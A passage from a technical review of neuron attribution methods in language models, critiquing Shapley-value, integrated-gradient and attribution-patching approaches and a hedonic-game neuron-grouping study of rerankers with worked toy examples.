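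Pairwise synergies also explain the gap between ablation drops and Shapley values, although the study doesn't make this connection. If neurons interact only in pairs, a neuron's Shapley value is its ablation drop minus half the sum of its synergies with every other neuron. For h1 this gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before. The formula fails when three neurons interact. In the product h1·h2·h3, each neuron has a drop of 1 and a synergy of 1 with each of the other two, so the formula gives 0, but the Shapley value is 1/3.

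### The second-derivative approximation

A layer with 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, too many to ablate one at a time. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore approximate the synergy with a second derivative:

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\,\Delta a_i\,\Delta a_j$$

where Δa is the difference between a neuron's activation with and without the LoRA update. The second derivative measures how much the gradient for one neuron changes as the other becomes more active. For the product h1·h2 with both activations at 1, it is 1 and the approximation is exact.

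For the toy scorer, the approximation gives 0 instead of 1. At the actual activations, the input to the ReLU is 1, and the ReLU is a straight line on either side of 0. A small change in h2 therefore doesn't affect the gradient for h1, so the second derivative is 0, even though the two neurons exceed the threshold only together.

The exact synergy of a smooth function equals the second derivative integrated over the rectangle between the two neurons' reference and actual activations. The approximation multiplies the second derivative at one corner by the rectangle's area. This works well if the curvature is similar throughout the rectangle. In the toy scorer, all the curvature lies on the line h1 + h2 = 2, which does not pass through that corner.

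SiLU spreads this curvature over a wider region, so it improves the approximation when the activations change only a little. With SiLU instead of ReLU in the toy scorer, the exact synergy is 0.76 and the approximation gives 0.60. But if all the activations and the threshold are ten times larger, the exact synergy is 10 and the approximation gives −0.07, because the input to SiLU is then 10, where the function is almost straight and its slight curvature has the opposite sign.

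The gates in these models are an easier case. If one neuron controls the gate input h1 of a later unit and another controls the signal h2 that the gate multiplies, the output is SiLU(h1)·h2. With h1 = 10 and h2 = 1, the exact synergy and the approximation are both 10.0. The approximation is therefore better at detecting neurons whose effects multiply than neurons that jointly cross a threshold. Small LoRA updates should also help, since they keep activation changes small. However, the study does not report how closely the approximation matched exact ablations.

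### A score taken at the layer itself

The choice of output creates a more basic problem. The score ℓ in these formulas is not the reranker's final output. Chowdhury and colleagues take the vector immediately after the feed-forward step and apply a copy of the weights that normally turn the last layer's vector into a relevance score:

$$\ell = w\cdot h' + b$$

This layer-local score gives every pair of neurons a synergy of exactly 0, although it was meant to find groups that are already synergistic at the layer where they form. The vector h′ is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, and the formula takes a weighted sum of its coordinates, so removing a neuron changes ℓ by the same amount whichever other neurons in the layer are active. The synergy is 0 for any activation function, and so is the second derivative.

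The same effect appears in the toy scorer, where h1 and h2 interact only in the ReLU that comes after them. If we took a linear score before the ReLU, such as h1 + h2 + h3 = 4, their synergy would be 4 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

The study reports clearly nonzero synergies, so the actual calculation must differ from the printed formula. It may include the normalisation that language models usually apply before the final score. The synergies would then come from this rescaling of the whole vector and not from anything the feed-forward layer computes. The published code could settle this, but until someone checks it, it is unclear what the synergy values measure.

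The study uses a second measure, orthogonal co-activation, which this problem doesn't affect. It multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between their output vectors. If the correlation is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.5, the value is 0.4. The value is higher for neurons that are active on the same inputs but write different information into the token's vector. The measure involves no ablation, so a high value doesn't show that the two neurons jointly affect the score.

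### From pairs to groups

Given a value for every pair, the algorithm, called PAC Top-Cover, divides the layer into groups. A neuron's preference for a set of neurons is its average pair value with its three best partners in that set. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw 800,000 random sets of 2 to 10 neurons and keep the 80,000 with the highest values.
2. For each neuron, find the best of these sets that contains it, and draw arrows from the neuron to its three best partners there.
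3. Find a closed set, in which the arrows connect every member to every other member and none of them leads outside.
4. Make this set a group, remove its neurons, and repeat the process with the rest.

Suppose each neuron in the toy scorer has only one preferred partner. h1 and h2 point to each other, because their pair value is 1. h3 has a pair value of 0 with each of them, so it points to one of them arbitrarily. The set {h1, h2} is closed and becomes the first group, which leaves h3 by itself.

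A chain of arrows can connect many neurons, so a group can be much larger than the sampled sets. A typical layer had about 500 groups covering roughly 14,000 neurons, including about 100 pairs and one group of more than 150. Each neuron can belong to only one group, even if it serves several functions. Chowdhury and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with considering only pairwise interactions and leaving out attention.

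If the 800,000 sets are drawn uniformly from 14,000 neurons, any particular pair has only about a one-in-seven chance of appearing together in at least one set, so often no set will contain both a neuron and its best partner. Since the algorithm already has a table of all the pair values, one could read each neuron's best partners directly from it.

### What the stability guarantee covers

In a hedonic game, a set of players blocks a division into groups if every member strictly prefers that set to its current group. Ruling out all blocking sets would require checking an enormous number of possibilities, so the algorithm comes with a probabilistic guarantee instead, which Chowdhury and colleagues take from earlier work by Jakub Sliwinski and Yair Zick. With enough samples, at most a share ε of randomly drawn sets block the resulting division, with probability at least 1 − δ. Chowdhury and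 colleagues set both δ and ε to 0.1.

This requirement is fairly weak because a set blocks only if all its members prefer it. If each neuron independently had a 50% chance of preferring a random set to its own group, only about 5.5% of sets would block, averaged over sizes from 2 to 10, and the division would meet the 10% limit.

The guarantee also takes the pair values as given and doesn't imply that they are accurate or that the resulting groups have much influence on the ranking. Nor does the proof directly apply to the algorithm as written. The proof uses the sum of a neuron's values with its best partners, which never falls as a set grows, while the algorithm uses their average, which falls when a second-best partner is added to a pair.

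### Measuring synergy within a group

Chowdhury and colleagues compare their groups with random groups and with two standard ways of clustering neurons that have similar activations, k-means and hierarchical clustering. Their first two measures summarise the pairwise synergies in a group C:

$$\mathrm{Pair}(C)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\Delta_{ij}}{|C|\,(|C|-1)},\qquad \mathrm{Ratio}(C)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\Delta_{ij}}{\sum_i(\ell-\ell_{-i})}$$

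Pair and Ratio both use averages over inputs. Pair is the mean synergy between two members, and Ratio is the total synergy divided by the total of the individual ablation drops. Only Pair is independent of group size, although the paper describes both measures that way. Ratio equals Pair × (|C| − 1) divided by the average individual drop. For a product of neurons that are all at 1, Pair is always 1, but Ratio is 1 for two neurons and 9 for ten.

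The table shows the results for the relevance task, averaged over the three models. The R² values in the last two columns measure how well the groups' activations match known ranking features and predict the target.

| Grouping method | Pair | Ratio | Drop in nDCG@10 | R² with best-matching feature | R² of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| k-means | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
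| Hierarchical clustering | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Hedonic, co-activation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Hedonic, ablation synergy | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The study reports that the hedonic groups gain an average of 0.29 in Pair and 0.49 in Ratio over k-means across all three tasks. K-means is the weakest baseline on both measures, although it is described as the strongest in the conclusion. The groups based on ablation synergy gain about 0.13 in Pair and 0.38 in Ratio over random groups. These groups should score well anyway, because the algorithm builds them from the same pairwise synergies that the two measures add up.

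The low scores for clustering may mean that neurons whose activations rise and fall together often do similar work, which would make them redundant. If so, grouping them would be a poor way to find synergy.

The values of the two measures are also hard to reconcile. If a group's neurons raise the score on average, its Pair and Ratio must have the same sign. Yet k-means has a negative average Pair and a positive average Ratio for every model and task. Averaging over groups with very different drops could produce this pattern, but the study does not discuss it.

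### Effects on the ranking

The ablation test is a better check because it measures the task itself. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the models on queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks, which they treat as out-of-domain data. The change of domain is small, because these tracks use the same collection of web passages as MS MARCO, the models' training data. On all three tasks, ablating a single hedonic group caused a drop 3 to 5 times larger than ablating a cluster. Ablating the random groups, which had the same distribution of sizes as the hedonic groups, had almost no effect, so group size alone can't explain the difference.

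The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning raised nDCG@10 by about 0.57, and a single group out of several hundred in each of eight layers supposedly accounts for 0.16. The drops for different groups don't have to sum to the total gain, since many groups could each be necessary for a good ranking. But Chowdhury and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged over all the groups or selected some. Their formula for the drop also uses the symbol for the layer-local score, so it is unclear whether they ranked passages by that score or by the model's final output.

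The other two tasks use models trained to predict simple text statistics: the share of query words that appear in the passage, and the average frequency of the query words relative to the passage's length. Both statistics lie between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. For the share of query words, the errors listed in an appendix are 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for LLaMA and 10.94 for Mistral. Unless the targets were on a different scale, only Pythia had learned the task.

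Ablating a group raised the error by 0.14 for Pythia and 0.13 for Mistral, which would nearly quadruple Pythia's error but increase Mistral's by only about 1%. The appendix describes models trained for 0.3 passes over the data, while the main text mentions three passes, so the ablation experiments may have used better models.

### What the groups' activations encode

The last two columns of the table use each group's average activation. Chowdhury and colleagues first correlated this average with a list of standard ranking features, such as the BM25 score, and kept the best match. For the groups based on ablation synergy, the best match had an R² of 0.55 to 0.67 across all tasks and models, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 for the clusters.

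They then trained a linear regression on MS MARCO to predict the target from the average activations of all the groups, and tested it on the TREC queries. R² rose from about 0.20 with clusters to between 0.42 and 0.47 with the groups based on ablation synergy. Random groups of the same sizes reached at most 0.12. These results are harder to attribute to how the groups were built, since the algorithm used neither the ranking features nor the regression target. But they concern the information in the activations, and a group can predict relevance well without affecting the model's score.

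The co-activation groups came second on nearly every measure, even though building them involves no ablation. This suggests that at least part of the advantage over clustering does not depend on the questionable synergy values. Combining neurons that are active together but have different output vectors seems useful on its own.

An experiment on handwritten digits avoids the problem of unequal group sizes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small gated network without attention, which classified 98.8% of the test images correctly. They treated the 256 coordinates of the vector passed from layer to layer as the players, and all the methods produced groups of about eight. Ablating a group formed using ablation synergy lowered accuracy by 0.91 percentage points on average, compared with 0.33 for hierarchical clustering and 0.18 for random groups.

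The digit groups were also easier to interpret. One was most active on zeros and eights, which share a round loop, and another on threes and sevens with a horizontal stroke at the top. For groups in the third layer, the most common digit made up on average 88% of the 128 images that activated the group most strongly. The share was 20% in an untrained network and 23% in one trained on shuffled labels, so the algorithm does not produce such groups from arbitrary activations.

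### Following groups through the layers

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to trace the groups in the rerankers from one layer to the next. They estimated how strongly two groups were connected from the sizes of the weights and activations linking them, and matched the groups with the strongest connections. They counted a group as persisting if it sent most of its output to one group in the next layer and supplied most of that group's input. If neither share was high, they counted the group as having vanished.

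Between 47% and 78% of groups vanished at each step, and at most 12% persisted. Many of the others split, and almost none merged. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence that the later feed-forward layers mainly filter and refine features rather than create them. They call the analysis exploratory, because each layer's output also bypasses the next layer and can influence any later one. A group that vanishes between layers 7 and 8 may therefore still affect layer 12 or the final score.

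## Where gradient-based approximations go wrong

More computation fixes only some of the errors in gradient-based scores. If the output is flat where one takes the gradient, averaging gradients along a path usually helps. But adding steps to the path cannot make its points more realistic or correct a poorly chosen baseline. It also cannot show how the network behaves with some neurons fully on and others fully off, which the Shapley value depends on.

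### Saturation

Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), with a baseline of zero and both activations at 1. The output reaches its maximum of 1 when h1 + h2 reaches 1, so either neuron alone is enough. At the actual activations the sum is 2, where the output is flat, so multiplying the gradient by the activation gives both neurons a score of 0. Along the straight path from the baseline, each neuron's gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so IG gives each neuron 1/2. The Shapley values are also 1/2 each, because whichever neuron is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing.

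Methods that use a single gradient are still common because they take so little compute. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which they note is a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Masking the neurons they selected, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left general language tasks largely unaffected. High scores therefore did identify important neurons, but this test can't show how many important neurons had low scores.

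Attributing a probability instead of a logit adds another source of saturation. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of its logit. Yamamoto and colleagues also weight each example by p, because they consider confident answers more reliable. The combined factor, p²(1 − p), is 0.148 at p = 2/3 and 0.0098 at p = 0.99, so a neuron that contributes equally to the logit in both cases gets about 15 times less credit from the more confident answer.

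### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Activation patching is a form of ablation that replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in output. Each activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

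$$\hat\Delta_i=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}(h)\,(h_i'-h_i)$$

Here h′ holds the activations on the other input. With h′ = 0, this is gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching gives low scores to important components. The first is saturated attention. If only one attention score varies, its weight after the softmax is a sigmoid function of that score. Lowering the attention score from 6 to −6 reduces the weight from 0.998 to 0.002, but the gradient at 6 predicts a fall of only 0.03. In the language model Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention scores. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less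 computation than two forward passes.

The second reason is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To disrupt these cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradients that pass through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. They examined three neurons whose ranks improved drastically. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. The correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differed between prompts.

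The corrected method, AtP\*, is meant to approximate activation patching, not the Shapley value. For 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), resetting either neuron to zero leaves the output unchanged, so a score of 0 is correct for activation patching.

Something similar happens inside attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call it attention self-repair. If a head attends equally to two tokens that supply the same information, lowering one attention score just shifts weight to the other token. Their formula for the gradient of the output z with respect to score a_j is

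$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

where s_k is the attention weight of token k and g_k is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. When all the tokens with substantial weights have nearly the same g, the gradient nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

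Integrating over all the attention scores together corrects this error. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 1 and 0, and their attention scores move from 0, 0 and 0 to 5, 5 and 0. The output rises from 0.667 to 0.997. The final gradient times the change in score gives the first two tokens 0.008 each, while IG gives them 0.165 each. By symmetry, the Shapley values equal the IG scores.

A single gradient can also overestimate an input's contribution. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. The gradient at that point is 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the actual change in the product as the input goes from 0 to 3. The average gradient over that path is 60, so IG gives the correct value of 180.

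### How much extra computation repairs

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where the errors of attribution patching come from. When a component's activation changes by δ, they write the error as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where Δ is the true effect of the patch and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component. It was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the activation function produced errors of more than 750%.

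They therefore compute the second-order term through the whole network. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which had to complete a sentence with the right name, and measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, relative to the range of true effects. This correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.5%.

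A second derivative at a single point can still miss saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − h) at h = 2, the gradient and curvature are both 0, but resetting h to zero lowers the output by 1. Taking five equal steps to zero, with the gradient computed at the start of each, gives an estimated drop of 0.8, because only the last two steps start below h = 1, where the gradient is nonzero.

Zhang and Wang also tested IG with 10 steps, varying one attention head at a time:

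| Model and task | One gradient | Five second-order steps | IG, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

If only one head varies, the exact integral equals the effect of patching that head, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. The results for GPT-2 and Qwen fit this. On the factual tasks, however, two quite different methods have nearly the same large error. On the name task with Pythia-410M, IG had an error of about 18.5% with 35 steps, slightly more than with 10. These results suggest that something other than step size causes the error, perhaps a mismatch between the activations that vary along the path and those that patching replaces.

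Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to predict which estimates are unreliable, by taking the ratio of its size to that of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. If a researcher can recompute the flagged components, these false alarms are less harmful than missed errors would be.

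### Paths through unrealistic inputs

Even an exact integral depends on the network's behaviour at every point on the path. The embedding halfway between a padding token and "python", for example, doesn't correspond to any token. The ranking model never encountered such inputs in training, so its attention weights and gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real passages. Using more steps doesn't solve this problem because it only adds more of these points.

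Lundstrom and colleagues review several attempts to reduce the noise in IG scores for image models. Some average the scores over slightly altered copies of the input, while others bend the straight path or replace it with a gradual removal of blur. These remedies don't transfer directly to text, where even a slightly altered embedding may not correspond to any word.

Edin and colleagues provide evidence that IG can fail badly on text. They scored input tokens, using the whitespace token as the baseline, and measured how much the model's output changed after they removed the highest-scoring tokens. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, IG got between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of six datasets, while multiplying a single gradient by the input got 0.27 to 0.49 on the same five. On the 3-billion-parameter version, IG got 0.46 to 0.65. The path, the baseline or a numerical problem could have caused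 the failure in the smaller model.

Layer normalisation causes a more specific problem for paths that start at zero. In a simplified version without mean subtraction, the layer divides each coordinate by the length of the whole vector. If h1 = 3 and h2 = 4, the first normalised coordinate is 3/5 = 0.6. Scaling both activations down by the same factor leaves it at 0.6, but its gradients grow as the vector shrinks, with opposite signs for the two neurons. IG gives the neurons scores of 1.64 and −1.64 with 10 midpoint steps, and 2.52 and −2.52 with 100 steps.

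Real networks add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 10⁻¹², the exact IG scores are 6.41 and −5.81, while the Shapley values are 0.8 and −0.2. Both pairs add up to 0.6. Nearly all of this change in output happens extremely close to zero, where evenly spaced steps would miss it. A hidden vector of zeros is therefore a risky baseline. The activations on a padded text are safer in this respect, because they normally keep the vector away from zero.

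Edin and colleagues treat the normalisation divisor as a constant when they compute gradients. This gives h1 a score of 0.6 and h2 a score of 0. The scores are stable, but they don't reflect that h2 reduces the normalised value of h1.

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces IG's straight path with one that follows gradients towards the model's output on the other input. The researchers study connections between components of GPT-2 models and show one for which the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They regard these flat stretches as a source of error. The new path improved their measure of how well the selected connections reproduce the model's behaviour by up to 17.7%.

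However, IG can be correct even when the path has a flat stretch. In the first example of this section, the gradient is zero over half the path, and IG still gives the exact Shapley values. Flat stretches mainly waste integration steps, which matters when there are only five, as in Zhang and colleagues' illustration.

Their method may well find better connections with the new path, but it also gives up completeness, so its scores are not shares of the output. It multiplies the average gradient on the path by the total change in activation, although the activations no longer change at a constant rate. For the output h1·h2 and the path h1 = t, h2 = t², the scores are 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1.

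### Baselines with a relevance signal of their own

A baseline should represent the absence of evidence, but the ranker may treat it as evidence. For example, the neurons that produce the padded text's 0.6 probability of relevance get no credit for it. A neuron whose activation stays constant along the path scores zero, even if setting that activation to zero would lower the passage's rank. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem for images, where black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, even in a picture of a blackbird.

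The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the output is h1 − h2, where h2 responds to padding. On the padded text, h1 is 0 and h2 is 3. On any real passage, h2 is 0. For a passage with h1 = 2, the output rises from −3 to 2, and h2 gets 3 of the 5 points just because the passage is not empty. Both IG and the Shapley value assign this credit. The triplet formula removes the error if h2 contributes equally to both passages.

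Using averages over real data as baselines also causes problems. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that defends IG for a network's internal features, points out that the mean activations of one layer generally don't produce the mean activations of the next. If a neuron's input is −1 on half of the passages and 1 on the other half, its mean is 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but the mean of the ReLU's outputs is 0.5. Scores calculated layer by layer from these means are therefore inconsistent with each other. A padded text avoids this inconsistency because one forward pass determines the baseline for every layer, but that baseline can still be misleading. Apollo Research concludes that it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

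### Combinations that the path never visits

The Shapley value depends on the model's output at points such as the one where h1 is fully on and h2 is fully off. IG's path never passes through these points, and the gradients along the path do not determine the output there.

Adding h1(h1 − h2)² to any function of two neurons with activations of 1 changes their Shapley values but not their IG scores. The added term and both its partial derivatives are 0 wherever h1 = h2, which includes all of IG's straight path from zero, so the IG scores stay the same with any number of steps. But the term is 1 when only h1 is on, so it raises the Shapley value of h1 by 1/2 and lowers that of h2 by 1/2. Multiplying the term by 100 would shift the Shapley values by 50, still without changing the IG scores.

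A trained ranker is unlikely to contain such an extreme term, but the IG calculation does not rule it out. The earlier argument that the two methods converge when many neurons make small contributions applies only to smooth functions of a single total. It does not cover this term, which depends on the difference between the neurons.

The single path can also make IG unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which a tiny change in the input can change the scores disproportionately. For max(h1, h2), IG gives all the credit to the larger activation. If the activations change from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01), the scores switch from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), while the Shapley values change only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51).

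### What the completeness check can detect

The completeness check can reveal too few integration steps or a coding mistake. But Lundstrom and colleagues note that every path from the baseline to the actual activations passes the check when the integral is exact.

For 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), raising h1 first gives h1 and h2 scores of 1 and 0, raising h2 first gives 0 and 1, and the straight path gives 1/2 and 1/2. The scores add up to 1 in all three cases, but they would also add up to 1 if a method ignored the network's structure and gave every neuron an equal share of the total. In the normalisation example, the IG scores of 6.41 and −5.81 also add up to the correct total.

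Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that completeness guarantees a nonzero score when only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this is true when no variable reverses direction along the path, but not in general. Hidden neurons can reverse direction, so we can infer even less from completeness about NIG scores than about IG scores for the input.

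### Is the Shapley value the right target?

Even exact Shapley values would leave some questions about the network unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods. When the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives every feature the score it would have on its own.

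They imagine a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the actual input, for example whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. The test has a specificity, the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis in any model where it is true, and a sensitivity, the lowest probability of rejecting it in any model where the second is true. The theorem states that

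$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the scores achieves 0.5 for both, so no test based on the scores can guarantee a better result.

An example with one neuron shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an activation of 1, both h and 3h − 2h² rise from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives the neuron a score of 1 in both cases. But at h = 1, the first function is rising and the second is falling. The proof generalises this example by showing that, for any local behaviour and any score, one can construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs outside the neighbourhood. This requires a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to include the adjusted functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

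The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not occur in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

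One recommendation is to define the question precisely and then test the model directly. In one example, the task is to detect whether a 5% change in ten features can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

Attribution may still be useful for finding neurons in a ranker despite these results. The experiments covered input features in small networks, and both questions were about the effects of small changes. Scores measured from a distant baseline are poorly suited to such questions. Researchers who study rankers more often want to know what happens when they remove a neuron. Shapley values aren't enough to answer that either, because they can be the same for neurons that only work together and for neurons that can replace each other.

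The ranking of methods can reverse depending on which effect a study measures. Edin and colleagues designed their modified gradients, called GIM, to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. They illustrate redundancy with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers both fire fatal shots, so stopping either one does not save the prisoner. On a benchmark that tests how well selected connections preserve a model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of IG. Zhang and Wang instead measured accuracy against patching one component at a time, and found GIM significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

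A commenter on Apollo Research's post is sceptical of IG because it relies on gradients at the baseline. The commenter also sees no need for completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the output, and thinks that no sensible method can achieve it and that attribution in general has the same problem. The objection to completeness would apply equally to the Shapley value, whose efficiency axiom is the same requirement.

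The reply is that scores need some normalisation, because without a limit on their total it is unclear what makes them attributions. This is a good argument when dividing a passage's score among groups of neurons, since otherwise adding a group to the list could increase the total credit. It is less relevant when choosing neurons for ablation, because only their order matters.

Apollo Research's other argument for IG is that rotating a layer's axes so that the whole activation vector lies along one of them should give that axis all the credit, since the other coordinates are zero. The post claims that only IG satisfies this condition along with completeness, linearity and two other standard axioms. As stated, however, the condition does not exclude the Shapley value, which also gives the inactive coordinates nothing if it is recalculated in the new coordinates with a baseline of zero. The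 claim also relies on Friedman's theorem, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem needs an extra axiom before it applies to neural networks.

The underlying concern is still reasonable for the vectors inside attention heads, but it matters less for a ranker's feed-forward neurons, which do have natural axes.

To combine scores from many inputs, Apollo Research squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that positive and negative scores cannot cancel out. This suits its purpose of measuring how strongly features interact, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness, meaning that they don't add up to the output.

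Kramár and colleagues don't need completeness either, because they use gradient scores only to decide which components to patch first. Patching then shows which components scored too high. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to look for important ones that scored too low, and they calculate an upper limit on the effect of any they might have missed.

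## Estimating Shapley values directly to check the gradient scores

One can check how close IG scores are to Shapley values by comparing them with Shapley values estimated without gradients. Direct estimation is too slow for scoring every neuron on thousands of passages, but a modest number of inputs is enough for a check. If the neurons form a few large groups, one can compute the Shapley values exactly.

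### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling, the simplest estimator, follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses only some of the possible orders:

1. Set all the neurons to their baseline activations and run the network.
2. Draw a random order of the neurons.
3. Switch them on one at a time in that order, run the network after each one, and credit the change in output to the neuron just added.
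4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders and average each neuron's credits.

The estimate is right on average for any m, and the scores always add up to the full change in output, because the credits within each order do. The typical error for neuron i is

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's contribution across orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. In the toy scorer, h1 adds 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so σ is 0.5. The typical error is 0.05 with 100 orders and 0.005 with 10,000. h3 always adds 1, so a single order gives its exact value.

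If each run of the model takes a millisecond, going through BERT-base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons one at a time in one order takes 37 seconds for one query and passage, and 100 orders take about an hour.

Following each order with its reverse often reduces the error without adding computation per order. If h1 comes before h2 in one order, it comes after h2 in the reverse, so averaging the two orders gives each neuron exactly 1/2. This average also gives the exact Shapley values for any network whose neurons interact only in pairs. Interactions among three or more neurons still leave some sampling error.

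### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou sampled orderings of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, using accuracy as the value function. A filter produces activations at many positions in an image, much as a neuron in a ranker does at many tokens. Ghorbani and Zou made the calculation feasible with two shortcuts.

One shortcut was to stop early. They removed filters from the full network in random order until accuracy fell below a threshold, then gave the remaining filters no credit for that order. This cut computation nearly tenfold, and the credit lost is at most about equal to the threshold. The shortcut could also work for nDCG@10, which should stop falling once the ranking is close to random. It suits a passage's logit less well because a logit has no natural floor.

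The other was to stop sampling filters whose rank was already clear. They wanted the 100 most important filters, so they kept a confidence interval for each filter's Shapley value and continued sampling only the filters whose interval contained the current 100th-largest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this cut the samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

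Removing the top 10 filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 randomly chosen filters had no effect.

Ghorbani and Zou also ranked the filters by conductance, the IG-based score that NIG computes more efficiently. They had to remove about twice as many filters with this ranking as with Shapley values to lower accuracy by a similar amount. For the class "carousel", removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy to 64% with conductance and 20% with Shapley values.

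This is evidence that sampled Shapley values find critical filters better than conductance does, but it doesn't show how closely the two sets of scores agree. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so conductance has to be computed on a smooth output instead. Some of its disadvantage could come from that difference in outputs rather than from error in approximating Shapley values.

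The two methods reportedly needed a similar number of passes through the network. This may be because the original form of conductance requires the derivatives of every neuron. NIG should require much less computation.

### Experts in a large language model

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied permutation sampling to a wider range of networks, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. The players were 5 to 200 hidden neurons in small digit classifiers, 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces, and 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each expert is a separate feed-forward network, which makes it a large, ready-made neuron group. Each of Mixtral's 32 layers has eight experts and uses two of them for each token.

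Sampling 1,000 orders for Mixtral took just under nine days on one graphics processor, or about three seconds per combination of experts. Even 1,000 orders may be too few to rank typical experts. If an expert's contribution had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across orders, the standard error of its estimated average would be 0.16 points. That is nearly half of 0.34 points, each expert's equal share of the model's 87.8% average accuracy.

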